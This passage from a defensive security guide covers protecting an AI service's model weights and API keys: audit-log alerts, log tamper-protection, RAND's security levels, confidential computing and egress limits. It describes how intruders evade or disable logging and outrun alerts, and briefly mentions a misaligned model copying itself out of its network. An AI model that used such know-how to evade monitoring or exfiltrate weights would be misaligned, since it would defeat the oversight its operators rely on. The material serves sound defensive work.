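If Jana was asleep at the time, one of those two machines probably leaked the key. The log shows which credential was used and who owns it, but not who stole it, because the source address may belong to a rented server or another victim's machine.

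If the caller used one role to take on another, the engineer has to repeat step 2. The word `upload` at the end of the role's name in the entry is a session name, which the caller chose freely. A company can require the session name to match the user's name, so that the first entry contains Jana's name. If a pod took on the role, the `AssumeRole` entry contains the pod's Kubernetes service account, and the engineer continues the search in the control plane's audit log, which shows who created the pod or opened a shell in it.

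All of this depends on the thief reading the file from storage. An intruder who copies the weights out of a running pod's memory makes no storage request, so CloudTrail has nothing to record. A log of network connections might still show an unusually large transfer.

### Three alerts for the example service

If nobody reads the logs, they are useful only after someone has discovered a problem another way. Three alerts would cover the most serious cases at the example service. They are in plain language here, and an engineer can translate them into the cloud provider's rule format.

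The first concerns the weights:

```
WHEN  a request downloads or copies a file in example-weights
AND   it does NOT come from the role model-server
      through the private endpoint
THEN  alert the engineer on call,
      once per identity every 10 minutes
```

The rule needs both conditions because a thief could steal a model pod's credential and use it elsewhere. It includes copy requests because a thief can ask the storage service to copy the file straight into another bucket. The ten-minute interval prevents a single download from setting off 17,500 alerts. The security company Elastic uses a similar rule to detect downloads of files that usually contain credentials, such as private keys (detection.fyi's *AWS S3 Credential File Retrieved from Bucket*). Elastic's rule counts only successful downloads, but for the weights it is better to include refused requests too, since hardly anyone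 has an innocent reason to request them.

An engineer should test the rule with a user account as well as a role. Entries for ordinary users have no role field, and some rule systems skip an entry if the field they compare is missing. The alert would then miss ordinary users, the callers it was meant to catch.

Amazon also sells a tool that looks for unusual numbers of requests, but it is less useful here. With ten pod starts, the bucket normally receives 175,000 requests a day, and one theft adds only 10%.

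The second alert looks for the pattern that Google saw in many cases of LLMjacking:

```
WHEN  a key, user or service account is less than 7 days old
AND   it makes more than 1,000 model calls in an hour
AND   its client's total calls are over three times the usual
THEN  alert the engineer on call
```

The average client makes about 83 calls an hour. The intruder in the Jet Night case made more than 1,000 a minute and would have set off the alert almost at once. The third line prevents false alarms when a large client replaces its key, because the client's total stays about the same. The alert would miss a thief who makes ten calls a minute, but a spending cap limits the damage. It would also miss a thief who waits eight days. A longer period would catch that thief but cause more false alarms.

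For hosted models that the company doesn't use, the threshold can be a single call, because intruders have switched on AI services in accounts that had never used them. The example service doesn't use Bedrock, so it can apply that threshold there. It can also select the data events for `bedrock-mantle`, which costs nothing until somebody makes a call. These events carry a different source name, so a rule written for the older endpoint won't match them. On the older endpoint, Bedrock writes a second entry when a streamed answer ends, to record the number of text tokens, so counting both entries counts each streamed call twice.

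The third alert protects the other two:

```
WHEN  someone stops, deletes or changes a trail,
      changes which events it records,
      changes or deletes the invocation log's settings,
      changes the log bucket's permissions or deletion rules,
      or disables the key that encrypts the logs
THEN  alert two people, by different channels
```

These changes are rare enough that a person can check each one. Deletion rules are easy to overlook, but an intruder can erase the logs without changing the trail by setting the bucket to delete files after one day.

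The company also needs an alarm for when logging fails. CloudTrail doesn't deliver log files when nothing happens in the account, so missing log files are weak evidence of a failure. But if the company turns on integrity checking, CloudTrail delivers a summary file every hour, even when there was no activity. The alarm should go off if no summary file arrives for two hours.

### A copy takes less time than an alert

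At 10 gigabits per second, a speed that many cloud machines reach, the weights file leaves in

140 GB × 8 bits per byte / 10 Gbit/s = 112 seconds.

AWS typically takes up to five minutes to deliver a log entry, so the thief may finish about three minutes before the alert goes off. On Azure, even the shortest typical delay, three minutes, is too long to catch the theft in progress. Stealing the smaller 35 GB version of the model takes only 28 seconds.

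An alert can interrupt the copy only if

delivery delay + reaction time < file size / transfer speed.

If the log entry arrives after five minutes and an engineer needs ten more to revoke the credential, the engineer can stop the copy only if it takes longer than 15 minutes, which requires a connection slower than about 1.2 gigabits per second. If a program revokes the credential as soon as the entry arrives, it can stop a copy over a connection of up to 3.7 gigabits per second. At one gigabit per second, the copy takes nearly 19 minutes, so a quick engineer could stop it, though few engineers are that quick in the middle of the night.

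The alert is still worth having because the company learns that somebody has its weights, can close the route before the next version is stolen, and can tell its customers and the police what happened. An intruder also rarely starts with the weights. He may first have to find the bucket, give himself permissions and create a key, and each of those changes is logged separately. In the CrowdStrike case, an alert on new administrator permissions would probably have given the victim more time than one on the burst of requests.

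### Keeping the logs out of an intruder's reach

Some attackers look for logs before they do anything else. In its 2024 LLMjacking cases, Sysdig saw intruders check whether the victim recorded prompts, and later saw some of them turn the recording off. Attackers who resell stolen access have good reason to do this, because a prompt log would expose their customers' requests. Elastic publishes an alert for changes to Bedrock's invocation log (detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*) and warns that an attacker could redirect the log to a bucket they control. AWS accepts only buckets in the same account and region, so the attacker would more likely choose one that nobody watches.

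After an intruder switches off a trail, AWS still records changes in its free 90-day history, which the intruder can't edit. Azure's activity log has the same protection. But the AWS history contains no data events, so if an intruder stops the trail and then downloads the weights, it will show that the trail was stopped but not the download. The third alert may therefore be the only warning of the theft.

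The simplest protection is to keep the logs in a separate cloud account. The trail delivers its files to a bucket there, so anyone with full control of the main account, whether an administrator or an intruder, can stop new entries but can't delete old ones. The company might give two people access to the log account, require a second login factor, and use the account for nothing else. Bedrock can't send its invocation log there directly because of the same-account rule, so the company has to copy it over. The example service's gateway has no such restriction.

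Write-once storage also protects the logs from their own administrators. The company sets a retention period, and in the strictest mode nobody, including the account owner, can delete or overwrite a file until it ends. This also makes mistakes expensive, so a company should start with a retention period of a few days and extend it once everything works.

### What a hash chain proves

A company may also have to show that its logs are genuine, for example in court or to an insurer. CloudTrail can compute a hash of each log file and, every hour, deliver a digest that lists the hashes. In simplified form, the digest for hour *i* is

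*D*ᵢ = (hashes of the hour's log files, hash of *D*ᵢ₋₁, signature of *D*ᵢ₋₁).

AWS signs each digest with a private key that customers never see, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If an intruder deletes their own entry from a log file, the file's hash no longer matches the digest. If they change the digest to match, its signature fails. If they delete the digest, the next one still refers to it, and the checking tool reports a period it can't validate.

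A successful check therefore shows that the log files are the ones AWS delivered. It can also show that AWS delivered none in a given hour, which is useful when a company has to argue that nothing happened. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* shows that the digest for an hour without log files contains an empty list.

The chain can't show that the log is complete. If nobody selected data events, a valid chain contains no trace of a stolen weights file. CloudTrail makes no digests for periods when logging or integrity checking was off, and the new chain that begins after the gap doesn't refer to the old one. When someone stops a trail, CloudTrail delivers a last digest that covers the stop command. An intruder who can delete files in the bucket could remove that digest and the last log files together, and no later digest would refer to them. The free event history would still contain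 the stop command.

The digests are stored in the same bucket as the logs, so a person who can delete the logs can usually delete the digests too. The digest chain reveals a deletion but doesn't restore the deleted files, so it can't replace the separate account and write-once storage. Delivery problems can also make the chain look broken until AWS sends the missing digests.

Even with CloudTrail's log file integrity validation turned on, somebody has to run a tool to check the logs, according to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*. The tool works only on files that are still where CloudTrail originally put them, so a company that moves its logs has to write its own tool. A scheduled weekly check is enough for the example service.

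### Whether to keep the prompts

The records described so far contain no prompts or answers. Storing the prompts and answers as well would add about 6 GB a day at the example service, or 180 GB over 30 days.

Detecting stolen access hardly requires the text of exchanges, because counts, times and addresses are enough to show that a key is making fifty times its usual number of calls. Payment details and timing can also link accounts without any text, though classifiers that look for distillation prompts have to read the prompt. Detecting harmful use can require the text. In the dating app and spyware cases, the misuse became clear only when someone considered many exchanges together. Without stored text, an operator who receives a complaint about a client can see how many requests the client sent but not what they were for.

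The same log is a tempting target because people paste contracts, medical details and, like the engineer in the Moonshot case, working credentials into prompts. An intruder who couldn't reach the weights might settle for the credentials. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a working credential, the example service would collect 100 a day and hold 3,000 after a month.

Prowler, a maker of cloud security software, recommends encrypting invocation logs, limiting who can read them and deleting them after a set period. The deletion rule has to cover every place where the text is stored. Bedrock, for instance, saves prompts and answers larger than 100 KB as separate files outside the main log, and these are likely to include long documents that customers have pasted in. Text can also get into the audit log unintentionally, because clients of `bedrock-mantle` can attach labels to a request and CloudTrail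 copies some of these labels unchanged.

A reasonable compromise for the example service is to keep the records without text for a year and the text for 30 days. The METR thief used the stolen key for three weeks, so with a seven-day limit, most of the evidence would have been gone by the time anyone noticed. The text shouldn't go into write-once storage for longer than 30 days, because the company couldn't delete it if a customer asked or the law required it. Only two or three people need access to the text, and the log account should record each time they read it.

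Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, won't accept even 30 days. Large AI companies offer some of them an agreement, usually called zero data retention, to keep no prompts or answers. The service can still check a prompt while it is in memory, store the classifier's result and the number of text tokens, then discard the text. It can also store a keyed hash of the prompt, which shows when someone sends exactly the same prompt again. Changing one word produces a completely different hash, so this won't detect a distiller who varies the wording.

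Such an agreement would also suit a distiller or a fraudster, because no one can review a wrong verdict once the text is deleted. The example service should offer it only to clients whose identity it has checked. It also has to make sure it can keep the promise, because an agreement to keep nothing also covers error reports, debugging tools and backups, which often contain whole requests.

### Two set-ups and their prices

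The minimal set-up in the table includes all four records, without prompt text, and the three alerts. The full set-up adds 30 days of prompt text, a searchable copy of the cloud's records and Amazon's detection of unusual activity. The costs are monthly and use AWS's published CloudTrail prices. They are based on ten pod starts a day, 17,500 file requests per start, 500 bytes per call record and 1 GB a day from the Kubernetes control plane.

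| Item | Minimal | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the account, first copy | $0 | $0 |
| Reads of the weights, 5.25 million entries | $5 | $5 |
| Kubernetes audit log | $15 | $15 |
| Call records without text, kept a year | $4 | $4 |
| Searchable copy of the cloud's records | – | $12 |
| Prompts and answers, searchable for 30 days | – | $95 |
| Detection of unusual activity | – | $20 |
| Total | About $25 | About $150 |

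Most of the difference comes from making the text searchable. In ordinary storage, the same 180 GB would cost about $4 a month, but each search would take longer. Ordinary storage is probably the better choice if engineers look at prompts only after a complaint. The separate account costs nothing extra, and write-once storage costs the same as ordinary storage.

A second trail can be expensive because AWS delivers the first copy of account changes for free but charges $2 per 100,000 entries for each further copy. Calls to the key management service count as entries, and the weights alone could cause 5.25 million of them a month, so a second copy would cost about $105 a month. For a company that sent a million calls a day through Bedrock's older endpoint, a second copy would cost about $600. Recording the same calls through `bedrock-mantle` would cost about $30 even for the first copy. The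 company can avoid the extra charge by letting several teams read one trail, or by excluding key management events from the second.

An engineer can switch on the minimal set-up in a day and test the alerts in another. The separate account, write-once storage and prompt log might take three to five more days, including setting the rules for who may read the logged text. After that, the main cost is staff time spent answering alerts. Ten alerts a month at half an hour each take five hours, which costs more than the storage. If most alerts are false, people will start to ignore the real ones too.

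## Stronger measures and the attackers they are for

An intruder who controls a model pod can copy the weights from its memory even if the service has set up all five baseline controls correctly. Stronger measures make this harder, but they cost far more and are worth the money only against attackers capable of taking control of a pod. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) set out a scale that matches defences to attackers, and other organisations have since adapted it.

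### Five classes of attacker

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods, though rarely against an AI company as far as anyone knows. The researchers then defined five classes of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC), and a matching security level (SL) for each.

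| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or one of the company's own employees | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
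| OC4 | State hacking group on a routine operation | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

An employee has much less money than a syndicate but already has access, so the two are in the same class. The budgets also exclude what attackers have already built up. A state can reuse hacking tools it already has, so a break-in may cost it much less than it would cost a newcomer.

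For each method, the experts estimated the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 security. Success means getting a step closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them. They gave a criminal syndicate a 60–80% chance of bribing or persuading an employee to help, and an amateur less than 20%. They gave the syndicate less than a 20% chance of placing its own agent in the company as a job candidate, and a top-priority state operation more than 80%. These figures are rounded averages of their estimates. The experts agreed fairly well about weaker attackers, but much less about what states can do.

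### Where the baseline falls on the scale

The table shows where each baseline control, or its nearest equivalent, appears in RAND's levels.

| Baseline control | Basic form | Attackers it is meant to stop | Stricter form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate API keys | SL1: no shared accounts or devices among staff | Hobbyists | SL2: hardware login keys for staff who can reach the weights |
| Rate limits | SL3: a limit on model calls per credential | Syndicates and insiders | SL4: a hardware limit on all outgoing data |
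| Network policies | SL1: a firewall and similar commercial products | Hobbyists | SL4: separate machines for the weights; SL5: a completely isolated network |
| Encryption at rest | SL1: encryption with at least 128-bit strength | Hobbyists | SL2: 256-bit strength, with keys in a key management system |
| Audit logs | SL1: a record of which account accessed the weights and when | Hobbyists | SL2: a record of all sensitive actions that nobody can edit; SL4: hardware protection for the logs |

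Rate limiting is an SL3 measure, but a company reaches SL3 only if it also has everything in SL1 and SL2, so rate limits alone won't stop a syndicate. RAND also considers measures specific to AI, including rate limits, less reliable than the rest. It estimates that a limit of 100 text tokens a second per credential would make an attacker spend months getting the weights out through the model's answers. At the example service, an intruder who had altered the model server to hide weights in its answers could send about 35 MB a day to one key at that speed, and would need 11 years. With all 500 clients' keys, he would need eight days.

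With the stricter settings from the earlier sections, the example service would meet the SL2 requirements for encryption and most of those for logging. It would still fall short of SL2 as a whole, which also requires an outside security review, qualified staff on call at all hours and hardware login keys. A hardware key is a small device that an employee touches to log in, and a fake login page can't copy it. Two keys each for five engineers would cost about $500, so the keys are probably the first thing the company should buy after the baseline.

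Even full SL2 security isn't meant to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

### Who uses the scale now

RAND says its security levels are neither a standard nor a compliance scheme, but others use them more like one. For example, Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework refers to them when it recommends security for models with particular dangerous capabilities. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to research ideas, listing 44 ways to steal them and defining five security levels. Ideas are harder to protect than weights because an employee can give away an idea in a short conversation.

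*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed successor, but it covers only the top level. The first draft was published in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes engineers from AI companies and data centre operators. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is a set of additions to an existing US government catalogue of security controls. Contributors include OpenAI's security chief, Google Cloud's security chief, who has since left, and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though they don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

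The draft protects more than RAND's original levels do, including research software and a model's inputs and outputs. It also treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. However, its main example is a company whose models do AI research internally, and its protected network has no parts that the public can reach. A company that sells access to its best model couldn't serve customers from such a network.

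Governments have begun to write requirements too. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert, reports that the US standards institute NIST released draft recommendations for AI data centres in the summer of 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author of RAND's report on model weights, proposes a national programme to reach the top level.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) devotes one chapter to safety and security. The code is voluntary and helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the chapter covers physical security and insiders as well as hacking, and that it requires an "adequate" level of protection. That standard leaves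 more to a company's judgement than a list of measures would. The code is aimed at the most advanced general-purpose models, so it probably wouldn't apply to the example service's 70-billion-parameter model.

### Fewer copies and a second signature

Every extra copy of the weights gives a thief another target, and a thief needs only one badly protected copy. At SL3, RAND allows copies only in a few centrally managed places, on machines that aren't used for less sensitive work. It lets at most 20 people copy the weights, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Some of the experts thought weights couldn't be secure unless a company limited access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

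Two-person approval closes a gap that encryption and access rules leave open, which is that one administrator, or a thief with his credentials, can change the rules. At the example service it could work like this:

1. No engineer has standing permission to change the weights bucket, the key permissions or the model server's code. Only a deployment program does.
2. An engineer proposes a change.
3. A second engineer reads it and approves it with a hardware login key.
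4. The deployment program checks that two different people have signed, then makes the change.

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance each year of obtaining any one engineer's credentials. With five engineers, the chance of obtaining at least one set is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The chance of obtaining at least two is 2.3%, so requiring a second signature reduces the risk by a factor of ten. This assumes that the thefts are independent. One infected program could reach every engineer's laptop, in which case the second signature would add little.

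To counter this, RAND adds a waiting period at SL4, for example 24 hours, between proposing a change to the code that handles the weights and making it. An attacker who controls several laptops then can't propose and approve a change overnight. The main weakness is any emergency administrator account that can skip the second signature, because a thief will look for it. The example service might still need one, since it has only five engineers and some outages can't wait. It should lock the account's login key in a safe and alert everybody when someone uses it.

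If the company makes 20 such changes a month and the second engineer spends 15 minutes on each, the approvals take five hours a month. Setting up the deployment program might take a week.

### A narrow interface to the weights

Most programs that work with a model can read its whole weights file. RAND recommends that even authorised staff use weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult. For serving customers, this interface can accept and return only text. Network policies restrict where the model server can send data, and a narrow interface also limits what anyone can request from it.

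It is easy to let the interface expose too much. If a function returns a single weight, someone could extract all the weights by calling it 70 billion times. A researcher who can run the model with any scoring formula can also extract the weights by choosing a formula whose result reveals them.

Researchers need more freedom than customers, and RAND suggests two ways to provide it. The first is to let them run any code on a machine whose total output is limited, for instance to 1 GB a month per person. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need over 80 years to copy a one-terabyte model, though 50 working together would need only 20 months. The second is to let them work without output limits in a closed room, on computers with no outside connections, provided nobody can carry storage devices in or out.

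Much existing software fits none of these arrangements. Popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals need full access to the weights, so a developer who adopts the rule has to rewrite the tools or move the work into the closed room.

### Confidential computing

Normally, whoever administers a machine can read its memory. With confidential computing, the processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operating system can't read. Recent graphics processors can join this protected area, and data travels between the two chips encrypted. This protects data that encryption at rest leaves exposed while the model is running, at least against an intruder who has taken over the host machine or a dishonest employee of the cloud provider.

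The owner of the weights also needs evidence that a remote machine is really protected before sending it the decryption key. Remote attestation provides this evidence:

1. The key service sends the machine a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
2. The processor and the graphics processor each compute hashes of the firmware and software they have loaded.
3. The protected area creates a temporary pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private key and includes the public one in its report.
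4. Each chip signs its report, with the random number, using a private key that the manufacturer built into it.
5. The key service checks the signatures against the manufacturer's certificates, checks the random number, and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts the data key for the weights with the temporary public key. Only the protected area can decrypt it.

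A thief who uses a stolen pod credential on his own computer then gets no data key, because his computer can't produce the right report.

The hashes identify the program that started, but the program may still have flaws, and an intruder who exploits one can read the weights. RAND therefore requires the protected area to run only audited, signed code that cannot output anything except the model's answers.

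RAND's 2024 report puts this measure at SL4 and describes the version for graphics processors as not yet ready for production, while RAND's later guide counts the measure as baseline. The products have improved since 2024, but Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. The protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the main processor being secure too, and manufacturers don't claim that their products withstand physical attacks. Current chips also can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data.

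In 2024, Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured the loss of speed on Nvidia's H100 graphics processor and found that most typical requests to a language model became less than 7% slower. The extra time goes mainly into encrypting data that moves between the main processor and the graphics processor, so long computations slowed least, and the largest model they tested hardly slowed. But they used one graphics processor, and the example service's 140 GB model needs at least two H100s. Protecting the traffic between those may slow requests more. If the company pays $30,000 a month for graphics processors and needs 7% more capacity, the measure costs $2,100 a month, many times the price of all its logs.

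In 2025, several university teams showed that an attacker with physical access could defeat this kind of protection on Intel and AMD processors. They put a small device, built from parts costing about $50 to $1,000, between the processor and its memory, and used it to record or redirect the encrypted traffic. One of these attacks, TEE.fail, obtained the keys that sign attestation reports, so an unprotected machine could pass the check. The manufacturers regard such attacks as outside what their products are meant to prevent. To attack a company that uses a large public cloud, someone would first have to get into the data centre and open the right server. Few criminals could do that, but a state might be able to, or might persuade someone who works there.

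### Keys and weights that stay in hardware

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it on request without revealing it. Cloud key management services normally keep their master keys in these modules, so the example service already benefits from them. However, the modules don't protect the weights once a pod has decrypted them.

For SL5, RAND proposes a device that holds the model's weights. It would run the model and perhaps adjust it, but no command could make it output the weights, and its enclosure would resist physical attack. Companies that issue the internet's security certificates protect their most important keys in a similar way, but those keys are tiny, and a large model needs many graphics processors that constantly exchange data. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and left open how a developer would train a model on one or copy the weights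 to new devices when demand grows.

### Limiting what can leave

A weights file is much larger than the answers it produces, so a company can slow all outgoing traffic to a rate that suits answers but makes copying the file very slow. On a link of 10 gigabits per second, the 140 GB file leaves in 112 seconds. The example service's answers total about 2 GB a day. If the only link out of the cluster carried no more than that, the copy would take

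140 GB / 2 GB per day = 70 days.

With that much time, a log entry that arrives five minutes late no longer matters.

The calculation assumes that the thief uses the whole link for 70 days. Clients would then receive no answers, and somebody would notice. To stay hidden, he can use only the spare capacity. If the limit is 3 GB a day and 1 GB of that is spare, he needs 140 days. Some spare capacity is unavoidable because traffic has peaks. The company can handle the peaks with a token bucket like the one for requests, except that it counts bytes and covers the whole cluster.

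Other assumptions favour the defender too much. The table changes them one or two at a time.

| Assumption | Size of the copy | Outgoing volume per day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 140 GB | 2 GB | 70 days |
| Lossless compression saves 30% | 98 GB | 2 GB | 49 days |
| Thief reduces each weight to half a byte | 35 GB | 2 GB | 17.5 days |
| A tenth of the file is enough | 14 GB | 2 GB | 7 days |
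| Four links, each with its own 2 GB limit | 140 GB | 8 GB | 17.5 days |
| Four links and half-byte weights | 35 GB | 8 GB | 4.4 days |
| Each text token travels in its own message | 140 GB | About 100 GB | 1.4 days |

RAND advises companies to assume that each weight takes up half a byte, and to allow for further tricks by treating the file as at least ten times smaller than it is. Seven days is therefore a more sensible planning figure than 70 for the example service.

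The last row comes from the way many APIs deliver answers, sending each text token as soon as the model produces it so that users can read along. Each token is about 4 bytes, but the formatting and addressing around it may add another 200. Legitimate traffic then comes to about 100 GB a day, and any limit high enough to allow it is nearly useless. The example service can avoid this by placing the limit between the model pods and the gateway, sending only the bare text across it, and having the gateway add the formatting. If it also compresses the text to about a third of its size, it can reduce the limit to 0.7 GB a day, which raises the original 70 days to 200.

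A limit on one link doesn't help if data can leave by another. The weights bucket has to be inside the boundary because the pods download 140 GB from it at every start. It must also refuse requests from outside the boundary. Full invocation logs add 6 GB a day to outbound traffic if the company stores them outside. On its own premises, a company can enforce the limit with a slow cable, which an intruder can't reconfigure. In a public cloud, it has to rely on software, preferably a firewall in a separate account that nobody can change from inside the cluster. Building and testing this might take an engineer a week.

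The strictest published limits don't suit a small model with many users. At SL4, RAND suggests limiting output to about 5% of the weights' size a year. For the example service that is 7 GB, which its answers would use up in three and a half days. For SL5, RAND allows 50 GB a month to leave an isolated network. At that rate, a thief could extract a copy of the example service's model, stored at half a byte per parameter, in three weeks. RAND had models of a terabyte or more in mind, and it acknowledges that limits may stop working if small models become dangerous. Thiergart and colleagues also require another control wherever the model isn't much larger than the output it has to send. To save capacity, they suggest removing the model's reasoning text before an answer crosses the boundary.

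Experts disagreed about this measure more than about most others. Some told RAND that it was extremely useful and hardly affected legitimate work, while others called it both ineffective and harmful to that work. They may have been thinking of different models, since a limit works well for a huge model that a few researchers use but badly for a small one with many customers.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had begun to limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its model weights. It described the controls as preliminary and gave no speeds. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had taken over much of its systems would struggle to copy the weights out before someone noticed. Outsiders can't repeat the 70-day calculation for Claude without knowing the size of the weights file and the speed of the links. Anthropic also reported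 more than 100 other security controls, aimed mainly at capable non-state attackers, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. A month later it published a design, developed with the security company Pattern Labs, for running models under confidential computing.

### Isolated networks

An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to the internet, whereas every other measure only makes attacks over that connection harder. Remote attackers can't send commands in or get data out unless someone physically carries them across.

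Thiergart and colleagues put isolated networks, called weight enclaves, inside a larger isolated network that connects a company's secure offices and data centres. Each enclave contains the weights and the few programs that need them. It is in a single building, and its outgoing link has a physical speed limit. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. Where the outer network runs between buildings, all traffic passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic. The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, including shielding to contain the radio signals that computers give off.

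These rules could make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, because the sites normally exchange huge amounts of data constantly. The draft mentions carrying disks between them once a day as a speculative option. It also leaves open whether private companies can check their employees' backgrounds well enough without government help. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that even the separate machines of SL4 were probably not available from standard cloud services.

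The example service can't run its live model on an isolated network because its clients reach it over the internet. It could train new versions on one, but it would have to give up its public cloud.

### Paying someone to attack

A company can't easily tell from its own records whether its measures work together. From SL2, RAND requires an outside penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. At SL3, the testers also receive the source code and an employee's credentials, because an insider or a patient attacker would have both. At SL4, the company tests the isolation of the weights by running software next to them that constantly tries to copy itself out to the internet.

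The example service could do a small version of this in an afternoon. An engineer would put a 1 GB file of random data in a model pod, try to send it to an outside server by every route they can think of, and then check which attempts succeeded and which set off an alert. A professional test would find more and might cost $10,000 to $30,000.

A decoy is cheaper still. The company stores a fake weights file that nobody needs for their work, gives it a tempting name, and sends an alert when someone opens it. Many of RAND's experts thought decoys ineffective, and a careful thief may recognise one. But a small file costs only a few cents a month to store, and the alert would expose a thief who opened it.

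### Staff and slower research

At the higher levels, people cost more than equipment. For SL3, RAND asks for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger. For SL4, it asks for about 100 people, including at least ten with direct experience of state hackers. At $200,000 per person, teams of 24 and 100 would cost $4.8 million and $20 million a year. An SL3 team would probably be larger than the rest of the staff at the example service.

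The number of independent defences also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each must work even if all the others have failed, because a state may know of flaws in common software that its makers haven't discovered.

The effect on research is harder to estimate. Engineers wait for approvals, work in rooms without their phones and can't install a new program until someone has reviewed it. RAND says popular machine learning software probably wouldn't pass the SL4 review because it depends on so many other programs. The measures that interfere most with everyday work were also the most controversial among the experts. Some thought that SL3 would stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If either group is right, SL5 isn't worth building, because it would be either unnecessary or inadequate.

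### Who needs more than the baseline

Many companies that serve a model have no secret weights. If the example service ran a model that anyone can download, a thief would gain nothing by stealing the file, and RAND excludes such models from its levels. The company would still need API keys, rate limits and spending caps, because its computing capacity is worth stealing. It would also have to protect any version it had trained further on customers' confidential data, since a model can repeat parts of its training data.

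Small companies with their own weights can also harm themselves by building too much security. RAND advises them to rely on large, established platforms because home-made security systems are more likely to add flaws than to remove them. If the theft of its weights would cost the example service $2 million, an SL3 team at $4.8 million a year would be a bad investment even if it prevented theft entirely.

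For the largest developers, the same calculation can favor SL3 measures. The computing for one of Google's Gemini models reportedly cost nearly $200 million. If SL3 measures reduced the yearly chance of losing such a model from 5% to 2%, they would save an average of $6 million a year, somewhat more than the team costs. These percentages are invented, and nobody has good estimates. The calculation also leaves out the harm to other people if criminals or a hostile government used a stolen model to attack them, so a developer that considers only its own losses will spend too little.

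Encrypting weights and logging every access can falsely reassure a developer of this kind, as well as its customers and regulators, because on RAND's scale both measures begin at SL1, which is reliable only against the most trivial attackers. Strengthening these measures doesn't help either, because better encryption doesn't stop a bribed engineer. RAND generally recommends completing one level before starting the next, except for measures that take years. Secure chips are the clearest example. Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers have to approach manufacturers while a chip is still being designed, because they can't add protection afterwards.
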